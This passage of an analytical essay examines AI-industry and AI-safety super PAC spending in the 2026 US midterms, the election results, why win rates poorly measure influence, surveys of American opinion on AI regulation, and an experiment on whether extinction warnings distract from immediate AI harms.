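Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Public First also has a committee for each party. Its non-profit parent, Public First Action, doesn't have to disclose its donors, but by the end of June 2026 it had said that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

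Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Many people assumed that the first gift would pay for election advertisements until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the company had forbidden that use. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in July that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election.

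A non-profit that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donations on elections, so the restriction limits election spending less than it appears to. It also doesn't bind Anthropic's staff. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, Amodei gave the network's super PACs $1 million in May, and five employees gave a total of almost $2.2 million in the 15 days before the New York primary.

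By late June, safety committees had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to a count by Transformer cited in Fortune (2026). Transformer had expected the restriction to leave candidates who favour safety laws even further outspent. Of the two main networks, however, Leading the Future spent more over the whole campaign, at $37.6 million across 50 races, while Public First had spent at least $24 million by late October.

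### Advertisements that did not mention AI

Many voters who saw these advertisements would not have known they were connected to AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least seven congressional candidates in Texas who had together received more than $2.8 million from AI-linked committees. The committees had names such as "Jobs and Democracy PAC" and ran advertisements that did not mention AI. KION reported that one advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, called him a "Trump conservative". A syndicated article on ArcaMax found that both networks had largely avoided mentioning AI.

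The early attack on Bores was an exception. Another was a Kansas advertisement in which the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

Leaving AI out of campaign advertisements makes sense if the aim is to win, since a Republican primary voter may care much more about Trump. But a candidate elected this way has no mandate on AI. The advertisements could still change how he votes in Congress, because he may feel grateful to the people who paid for them, even if they don't change anyone's opinion of AI.

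Build American AI tried to change public opinion. In May 2026 Wired revealed that the group was paying social media influencers to portray Chinese AI as a threat. A month later the Midas Project, one of the watchdog groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, linked the group to a set of fake accounts. One of them, "@JonathanDoomer", posed as a critic of AI while posting pro-Chinese views and memes that promoted violence. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. Accelerationists who accuse safety advocates of inciting violence have particular reason to object to a fake advocate who incites it.

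### The results of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to voters' anger about data centres. The table lists contests in which at least one side spent a substantial sum. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and from White's database. A dash means these sources list no notable spending by that side.

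| Contest | Spending by Leading the Future | Spending by safety committees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $16.5 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
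| Colorado 8th district | – | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary; $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd district | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques won the nomination but lost the seat |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |

The Alliance for a Better Future, which belongs to neither network, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas. All four lost.

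South Carolina came closest to a vote on the industry itself. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". But voters who resent data centres may have no view on whether developers should publish safety plans.

Public First overstated its side's success when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", since its side also lost in Alabama. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either camp lost in the closest races, so a good year for Democrats explains much of the pattern. The autumn races were also a weak test of either network's strength. Sledge calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He quotes Rick Claypool of Public Citizen,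 a campaign-finance watchdog, as saying the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, so it can try again.

### Why a win rate does not measure influence

After the election, Fairshake's spokesman said the cryptocurrency network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing causes.

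A committee can get a high win rate without affecting a single race. Suppose that it backs 90 candidates who are certain to win and 10 who have an even chance. If its money does nothing at all, it should still expect a win rate of

(90 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 95%

What matters is the difference the money makes in each race:

influence = chance of winning with the money − chance of winning without it

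Nobody can observe the second probability directly. The win rate also depends on whether one counts seats or dollars. White's *Election results*, a snapshot from election night, scored the primary spending of cryptocurrency and AI committees in 88 seats. The committees got what they wanted in 80 of those seats (91%), but only 72% of the money had gone to the winning side.

A low win rate can mislead as well, because committees often send money to candidates who are already in trouble. Experiments are more informative. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as mail and canvassing, and concluded that its average effect on vote choice in American general elections is about zero. They found larger effects in some primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested political advertisements in 59 experiments with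 about 34,000 people, and the average advertisement changed vote choice by less than one percentage point. Both AI networks were therefore sensible to concentrate on primaries, but they could expect to change the outcome only in close ones.

None of this measures fear or gratitude among legislators, which may be what the donors are paying for. A better test would be whether members of Congress whom the networks helped or threatened vote differently on AI bills from similar members whom the networks ignored. Researchers can begin once the new Congress meets in January 2027.

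### What Americans want from AI policy

Stan reports that voters had a more direct say on data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. No comparable vote has been held on safety rules, so the best evidence of public opinion on them comes from surveys. Two of the most careful are by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Gallup ran another for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to out-compete China in technology and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate support for developing AI slowly. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, commissioned a fourth.

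| Survey | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Greater worry: government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough | Not far enough 58%, too far 21% |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | Keep rules 80%, go fast 9% |
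| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Feeling about more AI in daily life: more concerned, more excited, or equally both | More concerned 50%, more excited 10% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | Not until proven safe, or never, 64%; as fast as possible 5% |

Gallup's question is the most useful for this dispute because it makes people choose between rules and speed. Among Republicans, 79% preferred the rules, so accelerationists can't attribute the result to Democrats. However, the question combines AI safety with data security, so someone worried about stolen bank details would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction. It also omits the possible drawbacks of slower development. Andreessen could fairly say that "more slowly" sounds harmless and that some people would answer differently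 if the question mentioned patients waiting for a cure or China taking the lead.

The institute's question has the opposite problem, because few people will say they want a superhuman machine that nobody has proved safe. The institute also campaigns for the answer it got. The result is weak evidence for any particular law, since "proven safe" could mean anything from a week of testing to a ban lasting decades.

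All four surveys also predate the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face and the export controls on Anthropic's models, so the levels may have changed. And people don't necessarily vote on the preferences they express in surveys. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### Trust in AI is not trust in the people who warn about it

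Pew found in 2024 that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Accelerationists can cite the second figure when they argue that officials would handle AI badly. But most of the same respondents feared that the government would do too little, so the figure doesn't show that people want no rules.

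Scientists do better. In October 2024, 76% of the 9,593 adults in another Pew survey had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. That question covered all scientists, and a respondent thinking of a cancer researcher may feel differently about someone who predicts the end of the world. A 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe is more relevant because it asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted to develop AI. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, while Facebook was among the least trusted. However, people who trust researchers to develop AI may not trust their warnings about it.

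None of these surveys asked what people think of AI safety researchers or the groups that campaign for safety laws. The closest result is from Gallup, where 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than chose the government or the companies. Many safety researchers would like to do this testing, but respondents may have been thinking of other experts, such as engineers at a standards laboratory.

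A person's opinion of AI does not determine their opinion of safety advocates. Someone may dislike AI because of job losses and think that Yudkowsky is a crank, or use a chatbot every day and admire Hinton for leaving Google. Evidence that Americans distrust AI therefore does not show that they trust safety advocates. Nor can accelerationists infer public contempt for the advocates from the popularity of the word "doomer" among officials.

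### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

AI ethics researchers such as Gebru fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it does in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, published in PNAS. In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how concerned they were about various risks.

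Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. They worried much more about the immediate harms in any case.

A finding of no distraction is only as strong as the experiment's ability to detect one. For two groups of 1,000 people each, the smallest difference that a standard test would detect four times out of five is roughly

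2.8 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.13 standard deviations

This effect is small by the usual conventions, so experiments of about this size should detect any large distraction but could miss a slight one.

The result is evidence against the simplest version of the ethics researchers' complaint, that people have a fixed amount of worry and more of it for one danger means less for another. It does not rule out a stronger version, that newspapers have limited space and legislatures limited time, so an editor or a committee chair may have to drop one subject to take up another even if no reader's concern declines. The result also may not hold for people who hear the same warning for years rather than read a few headlines once. Testing the stronger version would mean tracking news coverage, hearings and grants over time.

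The experiments partly support Sacks's claim that "propaganda money" turned Americans against AI, since they show that warnings of catastrophe can make people more afraid of one, at least during a short online study. But if people worry most about immediate harms, campaigns about superintelligence are unlikely to be the main reason they distrust AI.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling someone a "doomer" makes that person less credible. A simple experiment could show everyone the same warning, attribute it to an "AI safety researcher" for one group and an "AI doomer" for another, and ask whether they believed it and whether they supported a law such as SB 53. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The label might damage the speaker's credibility without changing support for the law, since most people seem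 to want safety rules without having heard of the people who propose them.
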